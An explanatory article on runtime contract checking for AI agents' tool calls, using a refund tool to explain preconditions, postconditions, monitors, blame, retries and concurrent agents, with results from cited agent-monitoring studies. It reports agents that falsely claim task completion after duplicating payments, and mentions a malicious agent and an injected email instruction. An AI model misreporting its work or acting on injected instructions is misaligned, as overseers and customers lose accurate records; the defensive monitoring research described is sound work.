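# Runtime contract checking and blame between AI agents and their tools

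## What does it mean for an agent or a tool to break a contract?

Runtime contract checking tests, while a program runs, whether its parts meet agreements that programmers wrote beforehand. When a test fails, the checker identifies the part that broke the agreement, a finding that programming language researchers call blame. Programmers have used the technique for decades on ordinary software, where one routine calls another. AI agents are a new use for it, because they act by calling payment services, databases and command shells, and a wrong call can cost money.

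### Agents and the tools they call

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary program that sends out the model's requests and brings back the results. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as a search engine or a shop's refund system. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats "an agent" as the harness and the model working together.

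To start a tool call, the harness gives the model a list of tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, each entry has a plain-language description, an input schema and sometimes an output schema. The model then produces a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Other code runs the operation. Usually that code belongs to whoever built the application, though Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The result goes back into the conversation, and the model continues from there. The trace is the recorded sequence of calls and results in one run.

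A contract for a tool call has two parties, the tool and the caller, which here means the model and harness together. The tool receives only the finished call. A request to refund 500 instead of 50 is identical whether the model picked the wrong number or the harness garbled the right one. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places the boundary inside the agent, at each point where the program calls the model and acts on its reply. The study examined 496 such points in 40 open-source agent systems and found that only 5.3% satisfied every constraint they should have. This inner boundary is useful to a developer who wants to know which checks a harness lacks, but not to the operator of a payment service, who sees only the call.

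The word "contract" also has looser uses in this field. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes tools as a contract between deterministic systems and non-deterministic agents. This is a fair description, but it contains no clause that a program could check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does have checkable clauses, written in temporal logic, but they cover the agent's whole trace. They consist of an assumption and a guarantee that the agent may still have to fulfill several calls later. The contracts at issue here each cover a single call and bind both the agent and the tool.

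### Design by contract

Bertrand Meyer came up with the idea of writing down the duties of both sides of a call, and built it into the programming language Eiffel under the name design by contract. The metaphor comes from business, where Artima's *Design by Contract*, an interview with Meyer, describes a contract as "a precise statement of the mutual obligations and benefits". *Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) starts with the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's duty benefits the other, since the client gets a delivery and the courier need not deal with packages that are too heavy, too big or not paid for. Meyer adds a rule of "No Hidden Clauses", under which a client who has met the listed conditions owes nothing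 further.

In software, the client is the code that makes a call, and the supplier is the code that answers it. A contract is a checkable statement of a precondition and a postcondition. The client must ensure that the precondition is true before the call. If it is, the supplier must ensure that the postcondition is true afterward.

Suppose an online shop gives its customer-service agent a tool named `issue_refund(order, amount)`. A customer paid 80 for an order and has already had 30 back, so 50 remains. Laid out in Meyer's table of obligations and benefits, the contract for the tool looks like this:

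| Party | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (client) | Name an order that exists, and an amount above 0 and at most the remainder | Exactly one new refund of that amount, and a reply that agrees with the ledger |
| Tool (supplier) | Record exactly one new refund of that amount in the ledger, and return a reply that agrees with the ledger | No duty to handle a missing order or an amount outside the limits |

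The precondition is close to a real one. *Create a refund*, a reference page from the payments company Stripe, requires the refund amount to be a positive whole number no larger than the unrefunded part of the charge. If 50 remains, a call for 20 or the full 50 meets the precondition. A call for 60 or 0 breaks it, as does a call with an order number that the model made up.

After a valid call for 20, the tool breaks the postcondition if the ledger shows no new refund, two new refunds, or a refund of 25. It also breaks the postcondition if the ledger is correct but the reply is an error message. The postcondition covers the reply because an agent usually has nothing else to go on. Anthropic's guide to evaluations similarly distinguishes a flight-booking agent's text "Your flight has been booked" from a reservation in the database. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and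 Zhang, 2026) describes a simulated medical records system that answers every attempt to write a record with a success message, although none of its code performs the write. The system's designers documented this simplification in their own paper, but nothing that the agent reads discloses it.

A checker needs to know what the ledger held before a recorded refund to establish that the refund is *new*. Eiffel's `old` keyword lets a postcondition refer to earlier values, for example by requiring a count to equal `old count + 1`. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise check an agent's tools using the state before and after the call, the arguments and the returned result.

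### The same contract as a formula

Logicians write a contract of this kind as a Hoare triple, {P} f {Q}, where P is the precondition, f the program and Q the postcondition. In words: if P is true when f starts, and f finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. The notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote it as P{Q}R, with the braces around the program. For the refund tool the parts are:

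- P: the order exists, and 0 < amount ≤ paid − refunded
- f: `issue_refund(order, amount)`
- Q: ledger after = ledger before + one refund of that amount on that order, and the reply agrees with the ledger after

For the order in the example, P comes to 0 < amount ≤ 80 − 30 = 50.

The triple is a conditional, so it guarantees nothing about a run in which P is false or f never finishes. Hoare adds the proviso that the program must successfully terminate. A refund call that hangs for an hour therefore does not violate Q, and a shop that wants an answer within ten seconds has to specify that too. *Behavioral Software Contracts* (Findler, 2002) puts time limits under quality of service, a separate category from type signatures, rules about the order of operations, and behavioural contracts, which consist of preconditions and postconditions. An agent tool's input schema works mostly at the level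 of type signatures. It can require the amount to be a positive number, but it cannot compare that number with what remains on a particular order.

A Hoare triple also has no parties. P is only a condition, and a call for 60 violates it, which makes the formula vacuous. Meyer made one party responsible for each condition, so a call for 60 is a bug in the client, and a false postcondition after a valid call is a bug in the supplier. Greenberg (2016) remarks in *Space-Efficient Latent Contracts* that assigning blame is easy when it is clear who calls whom, and harder once one side can pass the other a function to call back.

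Some conditions apply to the data across all calls, and Meyer calls these class invariants. They must hold after an object is created and after every operation that outsiders can invoke, though they may fail briefly during an operation. A sensible invariant for the shop is that refunds on an order never exceed payments, or 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid. The refund contract preserves it because a valid call requires amount ≤ paid − refunded, so if the tool carries out the call correctly, the new total, refunded + amount, is at most paid. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* describes an invariant as a general clause that applies to the whole set of contracts, so any other tool that writes to the ledger, such as one that cancels orders, must preserve it too.

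Meyer also says that when a supplier passes work to a subcontractor, the subcontractor must accept at least what the original contract required the supplier to accept and deliver at least what that contract promised. If the shop moves `issue_refund` to a new payment provider that rejects refunds under 5, a previously valid call for 3 will fail. The agent has done nothing wrong, because its contract hasn't changed.

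### Owing a condition and testing it

The code that tests a condition doesn't have to belong to the party responsible for making it true. Wayne's *Introduction to Contract Programming* gives the example of a bot that plays a number-guessing game and keeps repeating failed guesses. Either the game could handle repeats or the bot could avoid them. Wayne makes this the bot's duty, but still puts a test inside the game in case the bot has a bug. Similarly, in the refund contract, the tool or separate code between the agent and the tool can check the amount, while the duty stays with the agent.

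Meyer is stricter about this. A condition belongs either in the precondition or in the supplier's ordinary handling of cases, "but never in both", because every redundant check is more software that can go wrong. The client doesn't need to test the condition before each call if it can guarantee it some other way. An agent that has just looked up the order and read a remainder of 50 can ask for 40 without checking again. Meyer points out that this reasoning fails when several processes run at once, because another client can change the state between the test and the call. If two agents serving the same customer both read 50 and both ask for 40, the later call arrives with only 10 remaining, and the agent that made it has broken the precondition even though it checked first.

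A supplier can also take on a duty to refuse bad calls. Bellibatlu and colleagues audited a tool that adds mobile data to a phone line in tau2-bench, a widely used agent benchmark. Its documentation requires the line to be active and promises an error if that check fails. When they called it on a suspended line, the tool added 40 gigabytes, created an $80 bill and returned a success message. The code that should have enforced the check was present only as a comment. Under Meyer's basic scheme, the tool would have no obligations after such a call, but the promise of an error makes its behaviour a breach. The contract for `issue_refund` contains no such promise, so if the agent calls it for 60, only the agent is in breach, whatever the tool then does.

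### What "who is at fault?" can mean

Suppose the agent calls `issue_refund` for 20, and the tool records the refund but returns an error message. The agent sends the same call again. The remainder is now 30, so the precondition holds. The tool records a second refund and returns a correct reply, leaving the customer with 40 instead of 20.

The tool broke an obligation on the first call, and nobody broke one on the second. The false error message and the retry both caused the loss, since the shop would still have its 20 if either had not happened. Responsibility for the loss may lie with the shop, the firm that runs the tool, or the developer who set the harness to retry payments automatically. That depends on law, on agreements between the companies and on what people knew, and the trace contains very little of this.

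In contract checking, blame means only that a named party broke its obligation under a given contract. The breach can be harmless, as when an agent asks for 60 and the tool happens to refuse. If an impostor talks the agent into refunding 50, there is harm but no breach, because the author of the refund contract wrote nothing about identity. The party in breach may also have been passing on someone else's mistake. An agent that asks for 60 after a lookup tool gave it a remainder of 60 has broken the precondition, but the error started in the lookup. *BLADE* (2026), a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, starts from the premise that the error behind a wrong decision may have originated elsewhere.

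Everyday blame takes more into account. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instructs the people who label blame to consider whether someone acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily, and whether there are excuses. A check on the refund amount uses none of this information. A call for 60 is a breach whether the model miscounted or a hostile instruction in a customer's email steered it there. People also divide the parties differently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated causality and blame separately for a human user, a language model and the "agentic tool" that acts on the model's output. When the AI had a medium degree of agency, participants rated the agentic tool as more causal and more blameworthy than either the model or the human. A tool contract would treat the model and the program that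 carries out its requests as one caller.

Contract research has not always distinguished these senses. Findler assigns a failed precondition to the developer who wrote the call, and explains in a footnote that "blame" means holding the programmer accountable for "shoddy craftsmanship". It is easy to move from blaming the call to blaming a person when the software is hand-written, because a particular person wrote the call. But a model produces an agent's call during the run, from a prompt, a conversation and the results of earlier tools, so even a correct finding that the agent broke the precondition does not yet identify a person to hold accountable.

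## How is a contract checked while the agent is running?

A monitor is code that sits between the agent and the tool and evaluates the contract during the run. It can be part of the harness, part of the tool's server, or a separate program that forwards the agent's calls to the tool. Its position matters less than what data it can read. For example, a monitor without access to a shop's ledger can check that a refund is positive, but not that it is within the amount still refundable on the order.

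### One refund call, step by step

Suppose the agent calls `issue_refund` for 20 on the order from the earlier example. The 30 that the customer has already had back came in two refunds, of 20 and 10. The monitor works through seven steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool receives it and gives it an identifier.
2. It records the version of the contract in force and reads the relevant part of the ledger: 80 paid, two refunds, 30 refunded in total.
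3. It evaluates the precondition. The order exists and 0 < 20 ≤ 50, so the precondition holds.
4. It passes the call to the tool. For an amount of 60 it would instead refuse, return the reason to the agent and go straight to step 7.
5. It receives the tool's reply, which reports a refund of 20, and reads the ledger again.
6. It evaluates the postcondition. The ledger has exactly one more refund than before, for 20 on the right order, and the reply agrees with it.
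7. It stores the verdict together with the call, the contract version, both ledger readings and the reply.

It is easy to forget to record the contract version with the verdict. If the shop caps refunds at 15 on Tuesday, Monday's refund of 20 was still valid, and someone reading the verdict on Wednesday needs to know which rule the monitor applied.

A monitor can record its verdicts and still let every call through, even a call for 60. A cautious shop might run it this way first.

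A monitor's check can go out of date just as an agent's can, for instance if a second agent refunds 40 between the first ledger reading and this call's refund. Locking the order during the call prevents this, and so does having the tool check the amount at the moment it writes to the ledger. If the tool copies the identifier into the ledger entry, the monitor can afterward tell this call's refund from the other agent's.

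### Replies and effects

Suppose the shop adds a clause that the reply must repeat the order number and amount. The monitor can check this clause from the call and the reply alone. The clause "exactly one new refund" concerns an effect, so the monitor also needs the ledger's state from before the call. The example's ledger already held a refund of 20, so a monitor that read it only after the call would find that refund even if the tool had done nothing.

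The second reading should also be independent of the reply. If the tool answers both the refund call and the later lookup from its own cached copy, a refund that never reached the payment provider looks complete in both. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested an extreme version of this problem, using a service that returned inflated counts and adjusted its answers to the checking queries so that everything added up. The paper's full set of count checks, which used only that service's own answers, caught 2.8% of the wrong counts.

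Most systems researchers have built so far check tools' replies. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool's postcondition over its inputs and outputs. It stops the run if a cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status is not "cancelled", but a tool that returned "cancelled" without cancelling anything would pass. So would the simulated medical records system that reports success for every write. For file tasks, *SOTERIA* does require the agent to read a file back after writing it, but this is a rule about the agent's calls. Dip and colleagues list a read-back after each write as a possible check but did not test it. There is therefore little evidence on how well effect checks work for agents, even though they matter most for refunds, bookings and deletions.

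### When the verdict has to be "unknown"

Suppose ten seconds pass and the refund tool has not replied. The request may never have arrived, the provider may still be working on it, or the reply may have been lost after the provider recorded the refund. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) points out that a timeout does not establish that no matching record exists. The monitor can try to read the ledger. A matching record would confirm the refund, but the lack of one would not rule it out, because the provider could still record it later.

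| Situation | What the readings establish | Verdict on the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, and the ledger holds a new refund with this call's identifier | The tool recorded the refund | Holds |
| Timeout, and the ledger holds no new refund | The tool has not recorded it so far | Unknown |
| The reply is "accepted", and the provider books refunds overnight | The tool took the request | Unknown until the next day |
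| The monitor cannot read the ledger | Only what the reply contains | Unknown |
| The ledger holds two new refunds without identifiers | This call or another client may have caused the second | Unknown |

A deadline in the contract can turn some inconclusive verdicts into definite ones. If the postcondition requires the refund to be in the ledger within 24 hours, a refund that is still missing after 24 hours is a breach.

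It can also be unknown whether a precondition holds. If the ledger is down at step 2, the monitor must either refuse a call that may be valid or allow one that may be invalid. Neither outcome is evidence that the agent broke the contract.

If a harness treats "unknown" as "failed" and sends the call again, it can pay a customer's refund twice, though repeating a lookup is harmless. In the Soteria system, when a tool call fails with an error such as a network timeout, the model receives the error and can retry from the same point. Before retrying a payment, the harness should check the ledger, or it should use a provider that recognises repeated requests. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sends every call twice as a precaution. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for their own system, which resends only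 calls whose results fail a check.

### What the Model Context Protocol gives a monitor

A monitor for a tool on the Model Context Protocol can start with the tool's schemas. The 28 July 2026 version of the protocol's *Tools* requires every tool to have an input schema and allows it an output schema. Both use JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. The input schema for `issue_refund` can reject a call for 0 but not one for 60, because it cannot look up the remainder.

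An output schema has a similar gap. It describes only the reply, so it can require the reply to contain an amount, but it can't require that amount to match the one in the call. Neither schema can compare the ledger before and after the call.

The protocol also separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. Protocol errors cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors. Tool execution errors cover failures of an underlying service, invalid inputs and violations of business rules, and they arrive inside an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true. A refused refund of 60 and a crash at the payment provider can therefore carry the same flag, though only the first follows a mistake by the agent. The flag is also part of the tool's reply, so it doesn't prove whether the action took effect. In the earlier case where the tool recorded a refund and returned an error,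 `isError` would be true even though the money had been paid out.

Servers have stricter validation duties than clients. Servers must validate all inputs, and if they declare an output schema, their structured results must conform to it. Clients should validate results against that schema, but this is not required. They must treat a tool's annotations about its own behaviour as untrusted unless they trust the server, since the annotations can be wrong. A draft on the Model Context Protocol site also advises clients to set timeouts and log tool use.

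Simple checks at this level can still prevent many wrong answers. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine public research services in which they had changed the name of one search filter. The services ignored the wrong name and returned far too many results. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. That rate fell to 28.6% with a strict schema on the call, and to 21.0% with a check against the service's published list of parameters. But when the documentation had the right parameter name and the wrong date format, every answer was wrong even with the parameter check.

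### Refusing a bad call before it runs

Soteria uses contracts on single tool calls and rules that cover the whole run. For example, one airline rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after a tool has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of it. A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the policy document and the tool descriptions, and people then correct them, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

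Before it acts, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language, with branches for the results that tools may return. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then checks that every planned call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, a plan fails if it cancels without checking for flown flights. When a plan fails, the planner can try again up to eight times. Dafny assumes that each tool will meet its postcondition.

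The agent may depart from its plan, and some plans are never fully verified, so a monitor checks each call again during the run. If a call breaks a precondition or a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason, and the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan to find another way forward. After the call, the monitor checks the reply, and the run ends if a postcondition fails, because the plan was verified on the assumption that the postcondition would hold.

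He and colleagues ran Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and counted no violations. The best competing method kept 93.0% of tasks free of violations in any test. The rules that define a violation are the same ones the monitor enforces, and the researchers corrected and added rules while auditing their results, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The monitor is still necessary, because on 50 airline tasks, verified plans without it led to 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash.

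Task success is a better test, because blocking calls doesn't complete a task. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of the airline tasks without a violation, against 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, against 46.5%. On file and document tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark, it completed only 18.6%, against 11.6%. The advantage was also much smaller when the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning attempts instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without plans, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

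Planning accounts for most of the added cost. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without any guardrail, because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Toolathlon needs only one plan per task, and Soteria reduced the cost there from $0.97 to $0.43. The monitor takes negligible time, and by blocking bad calls early it cut the median step from about 2.5 seconds to about 1 second. He and colleagues' metrics don't include the number of valid calls that the monitor blocked, so its rate of false alarms is unclear.

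Proof-Carrying Contracts go further and make the agent prove that each call is allowed. The parties first agree on a constraint that must always hold, such as refunded ≤ paid. They describe each tool as a relation D(i, s, s′), which is true if a call with input i that starts in state s may pass through or end in state s′. Adding a precondition, Pre, gives a restricted tool:

D restricted to Pre (i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

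For the refund tool, let s be the ledger with 30 refunded. If the input is 20, Pre is true, and the relation permits s′ to be a ledger with 30 refunded, before the tool records the refund, or one with 50 refunded, after it does. If the input is 60, Pre is false, so the relation permits no s′.

To make a call, the agent must prove that at least one transition is permitted and that every permitted state satisfies the constraint. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The first requirement stops the agent from meeting the second with a call that permits no transitions. With 60 as the input, there are no permitted states, so all of them trivially satisfy the constraint, just as a Hoare triple is trivially true of a call that breaks its precondition.

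The proof must hold in every state compatible with what the agent can see. An agent that has not looked up the order cannot rule out that only 10 remains, so it must look up the order before it can prove that a refund of 20 is valid. The proof must also hold if the state changes between the reading and the call, within a limited number of the Airlock's own control steps. This covers the case where the second agent refunds 40 during that interval, provided that the model of the ledger includes such changes.

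Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint then holds throughout the run for any agent, even a malicious one. The proof assumes that D covers everything the tool can do. If the payment provider records two refunds for one call and D permits only one, the theorem no longer applies, so a monitor is still useful for checking the tool's side. They have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, but leave practical evaluation to later work, so the guarantee's effect on ordinary tasks is still unknown. That evaluation should measure, among other things, how long agents spend finding proofs and how many requests expire before a proof is ready.

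### Exact checks, learned checks and false alarms

Results are harder to check than calls when nobody has written a postcondition or the monitor cannot see the true answer. SilentGuard, built by Dip and colleagues, checks results against facts that must be true of any correct service. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples passed quality control. The harness makes two further queries, for tumour samples that did not pass and for all tumour samples. If 90 passed and 60 did not, the total must be 150. A service that ignores the quality filter returns 150 for all three queries, and the check fails because 150 + 150 does not equal 150. The harness repeats the call once, and if the check fails again, it withholds the number.

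This is an exact check. A learned check comes from examples of clean responses, such as "the price is always positive" or "the reply always repeats the customer's ID". It can raise a false alarm if the examples missed a legitimate exception. SilentGuard estimates the chance of this as

false-alarm rate ≈ 1/(n + 2)

where n is the number of clean examples on which the check held. This is Laplace's rule of succession. If every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, then after n clean examples without an alarm the expected rate is (0 + 1)/(n + 2). SilentGuard withholds a result if the estimate for a failed check is at most 1%, and otherwise only adds a warning. With n = 98 the estimate is 1/100, which just reaches the cutoff. With n = 97 it is 1/99, or about 1.01%, and the agent still gets the result.

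No learned check in the experiments had more than 52 examples, well short of 98. At n = 52 the estimate is 1/54, or about 1.85%, so in practice SilentGuard withheld results on exact checks and warned on learned ones. The estimate is also valid only if the examples resemble the current call. For example, 98 small refunds are weak evidence of what a correct reply to the first very large refund looks like.

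The estimate for an exact check is zero, but the sum can fail for a correct count if the data changes between queries or some records have no value for the field. The sum held on all 25 live queries that the researchers tried, which is a small sample.

SilentGuard reduced the share of wrong answers across seven open-weight models from 74.0% to 1.7% on the faults it was built to catch. When the harness left the faulty number in place and added a warning, 70.1% of answers were still wrong. SilentGuard rarely recovered the right number, however. In 95.8% of faulty runs the agent answered that it could not determine the count, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Accuracy on fault-free tasks stayed at 84.9%. In a test without a model, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers on six new fault types only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A faulty run took 18.9 seconds with SilentGuard instead of 9.2 and used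 almost three times as many tokens, although the checks needed no extra model call.

The monitor in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) uses learned checks and public schemas, and it never withholds anything. When a result breaks a check, the monitor appends a note to the result that names the broken property and lists other tools the agent could try. On difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects faults into tool results, the checks flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of clean results.

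Most tool results are clean, so even a false-alarm rate of 1.39% can produce many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 results are faulty, these rates would produce about 80 correct alarms and 138 false ones, so blaming the tool on the basis of an alarm alone would be wrong more often than right. Detection also fell to about 46% on faults modelled on real incidents. The monitor caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. Dip and colleagues tried the same kind of learned check on their wrong counts, where it was useless because it fired less often in faulty runs (3.5%) than in clean ones (6.2%).

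The notes helped agents on some benchmarks and not on others. Across four models on ToolMaze, completed tasks rose from 35 to 90 out of 320. In a simulated shop, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 6 to 20 out of 50 when the fault was an impossible order status, but stayed at 35 out of 50 when the payment total was wrong. On held-out tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the monitor raised an alarm in all 32 faulty runs, but the agent completed 25 tasks with or without it. Most of those runs succeeded despite the fault even without the monitor, so there were few failures to prevent. On clean ToolMaze runs, agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor, though five tasks succeeded only with it and five others only without it.

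In a comparison on 80 ToolMaze tasks, the notes added 7% to the cost of running the agent, while a second model that reviewed each call added 498%. Panthi and Abdelfattah also found that agents given a warning without the list of other tools did no better than agents given no warning, and that putting the list back raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

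## When a postcondition fails, is the caller or the tool at fault?

The answer depends on the precondition. If it held, a broken postcondition is the tool's fault. If it did not, the fault is the caller's, whatever the tool did next. A monitor sometimes cannot establish one of the two conditions, so the full rule has nine cases. In this table the agent is the caller:

| | Postcondition held | Postcondition broken | Postcondition unknown |
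|---|---|---|---|
| **Precondition held** | Nobody in breach | Tool in breach | Agent cleared, tool undecided |
| **Precondition broken** | Agent in breach | Agent in breach | Agent in breach |
| **Precondition unknown** | Tool cleared, agent undecided | Agent or tool in breach, but not both | Nothing established |

Once the monitor has found a broken precondition, the postcondition can't change the verdict. The hardest case is an unknown precondition with a broken postcondition. Either the caller or the tool is in breach, but the monitor needs another ledger reading to find out which. It should therefore store the reason for each "unknown" along with the verdict. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for agents that support military staff work, combining the results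 of separate checks in a four-valued logic that tracks where each result came from.

### Why a broken precondition releases the tool

Like the courier who receives an oversized package, a routine whose precondition fails is "not bound to do anything", as Meyer puts it.

Assume-guarantee reasoning, a method for specifying the parts of a system separately, expresses the same rule with sets. Take every possible refund call together with everything that could follow it. Let A be the set of cases in which the assumption holds, meaning that the call is valid. Let G be the set in which the guarantee holds, meaning that the ledger and the reply are right. The tool meets its contract if

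behaviours of the tool ⊆ G ∪ not-A

A valid call for 20 that the tool books as 20 is in G. An invalid call for 60 is in not-A, whatever the tool does with it. A valid call for 20 that the tool books as 25 is in neither set, so the tool has breached the contract.

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) identifies G ∪ not-A as the largest guarantee that leaves a contract with assumption A and guarantee G unchanged. For a tool call, this set covers every case where the result is correct or the call is invalid. Any other case would be a valid call with a wrong result, which the contract forbids.

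The method also explains why a wrong refund has exactly one culprit under these two contracts. Write P for the cases with a valid call and Q for those with a correct refund. The agent owes P and assumes nothing. The tool assumes P and owes Q ∪ not-P. By the composition rule in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the two together guarantee the intersection of what each guarantees:

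P ∩ (Q ∪ not-P) = P ∩ Q

The combined assumption is P ∪ not-(P ∩ Q), which covers every case. So if both parties keep their contracts, every call is valid and every refund is correct. If a refund is wrong, at least one party has breached its contract, and only one can have, because the agent is in breach only when P fails and the tool only when P holds.

Releasing a tool from its entire guarantee whenever an assumption fails can be too lenient. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, imagine a coach who promises the owners a win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by injuring a player. They also describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes at a time, which could stop serving all planes when too many arrive and still satisfy its specification. They prefer to rank outcomes so that a system gets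 credit for meeting its guarantee even after the assumption fails.

Both problems can occur with refunds. If an agent makes an invalid call for a refund of 60, the tool is free of blame whether it refuses the call or pays out 6,000, unless the contract also requires it to refuse. If one company runs both the lookup tool and the refund tool, an error in the lookup can lead the agent to make an invalid call, which frees the refund tool from its obligation. A separate contract on the lookup would catch the error, because the lookup's postcondition would fail first.

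### Two calls with a clear verdict

In the running example, where 50 remains, an agent that asks for 60 breaches the contract whether or not the postcondition holds. If the tool refuses, it issues no new refund and the postcondition is false. If it pays 60 and reports this correctly, the postcondition is true, although the shop loses 10.

If the agent asks for 50 and the tool books 500, the tool is in breach, because the precondition held (50 ≤ 50). Establishing this requires a record of the call as it left the agent, since the agent would be in breach if the agent's harness had garbled the amount.

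### A retry that pays twice

Suppose the agent requests a refund of 20 and gets no answer. It reads the ledger, finds no new refund and sends the request again. The first request was only slow, so the provider books both refunds and the customer receives 40.

Neither the caller nor the tool has broken the contract. Both calls were valid, and each led to exactly one refund. The first reply never arrived, but the contract sets no deadline for it. The shop has lost 20 because the contract doesn't specify whether a repeated request means a second refund.

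*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that if a request can be delayed indefinitely, no amount of checking before a retry lets an agent always complete its task without ever duplicating it. The first request may be lost or still on its way, and until it arrives, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes its task must resend if the request was lost, so it also resends if the request was only delayed, and a payment would then be made twice. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long and then check.

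Li tested nine models in simulated services that recorded every effect in a ledger. The six strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when it had gone through and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still in transit. Across all nine models, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending a request that was still in transit, and all of them still caused a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so its final report is poor evidence of what happened.

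The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the service recognise a repeat. A clause about keys gives each party a duty. The agent must attach a key and reuse it when it retries, and the tool must act at most once per key. The contract can now decide the double refund:

| What happened before the double refund | Party in breach |
|---|---|
| The agent retried with the same key | Tool |
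| The agent retried with a new key | Agent |
| The agent sent the first request without a key | Agent |
| The network delivered one request with a key twice | Tool |

When Li let every action that was unsafe to repeat accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Among delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. But 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key caused one, as did both retries with a changed key. Under the clause above, the agent would be at fault for all of these duplicates.

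That would include some cases in which the model did nothing wrong. Li also tested a harness that retried failed requests without showing the model the first failure. With this harness, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Under a tool contract, this is still the agent's breach if the requests lack keys, because the model and the harness are one caller.

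How a harness builds its keys can also affect the verdict. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. If a harness recomputed this key for each attempt, a retry in the next interval would get a new one. Two intended refunds of the same amount on one order within an interval would share a key, and the customer would get only one.

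### Two agents and one remainder

Keys do not help when two agents act independently, because their requests are different. Suppose both read a remainder of 50 and both ask for 50. The tool books both, so the customer has had 130 back on an order of 80. The verdict depends on when and how the monitor checks:

- If it evaluates each precondition at the moment of the write, the second agent is in breach, as in the earlier example where both asked for 40.
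- If it evaluates both preconditions before either write, both hold. If it can also match each refund to its call, nobody is in breach.
- If it evaluates them early and cannot match refunds to calls, it sees two new refunds after one call and may blame the tool.

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this failure stale authorization. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits, and two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit from different accounts. Both requests pass the check because either one alone would stay within the budget, but together they bring the team's spending to 11. The conflict is easy to miss because the accounts are different. To prevent it, Peng and Wu require that the state immediately before each effect permit that effect.

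It is still unclear who should be responsible for this. In *Contracts for concurrency*, Nienaltowski, Meyer and Ostroff (2007) hold the caller responsible only for breaches it could have avoided, which are breaches of "controlled" clauses. A clause is controlled if the caller has exclusive access to everything the clause mentions. Under this rule, the agent is always responsible for requesting a positive amount, but it is responsible for staying within the amount left to refund only if it has locked the order. Otherwise the call waits until the condition becomes true, as a program taking items from an empty queue waits for a new one. Waiting makes little sense for a refund, because the amount left to refund on a fully refunded order doesn't normally increase.

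A better clause for `issue_refund` would require the tool to check the remainder as it writes and refuse the call if too little is left, without blaming the agent for the refusal. Under this clause, the tool would be in breach if it paid both refunds.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how much the timing of the check matters by running 16 kinds of operation on a real database and changing the data between the check and the write. Checking before the write produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as not checking at all. Putting the condition inside the write produced no unsafe writes. When changes arrived at random times instead, checking first was unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between the check and the write was so short. A shop that checks first could therefore run for months before its first wrong verdict.

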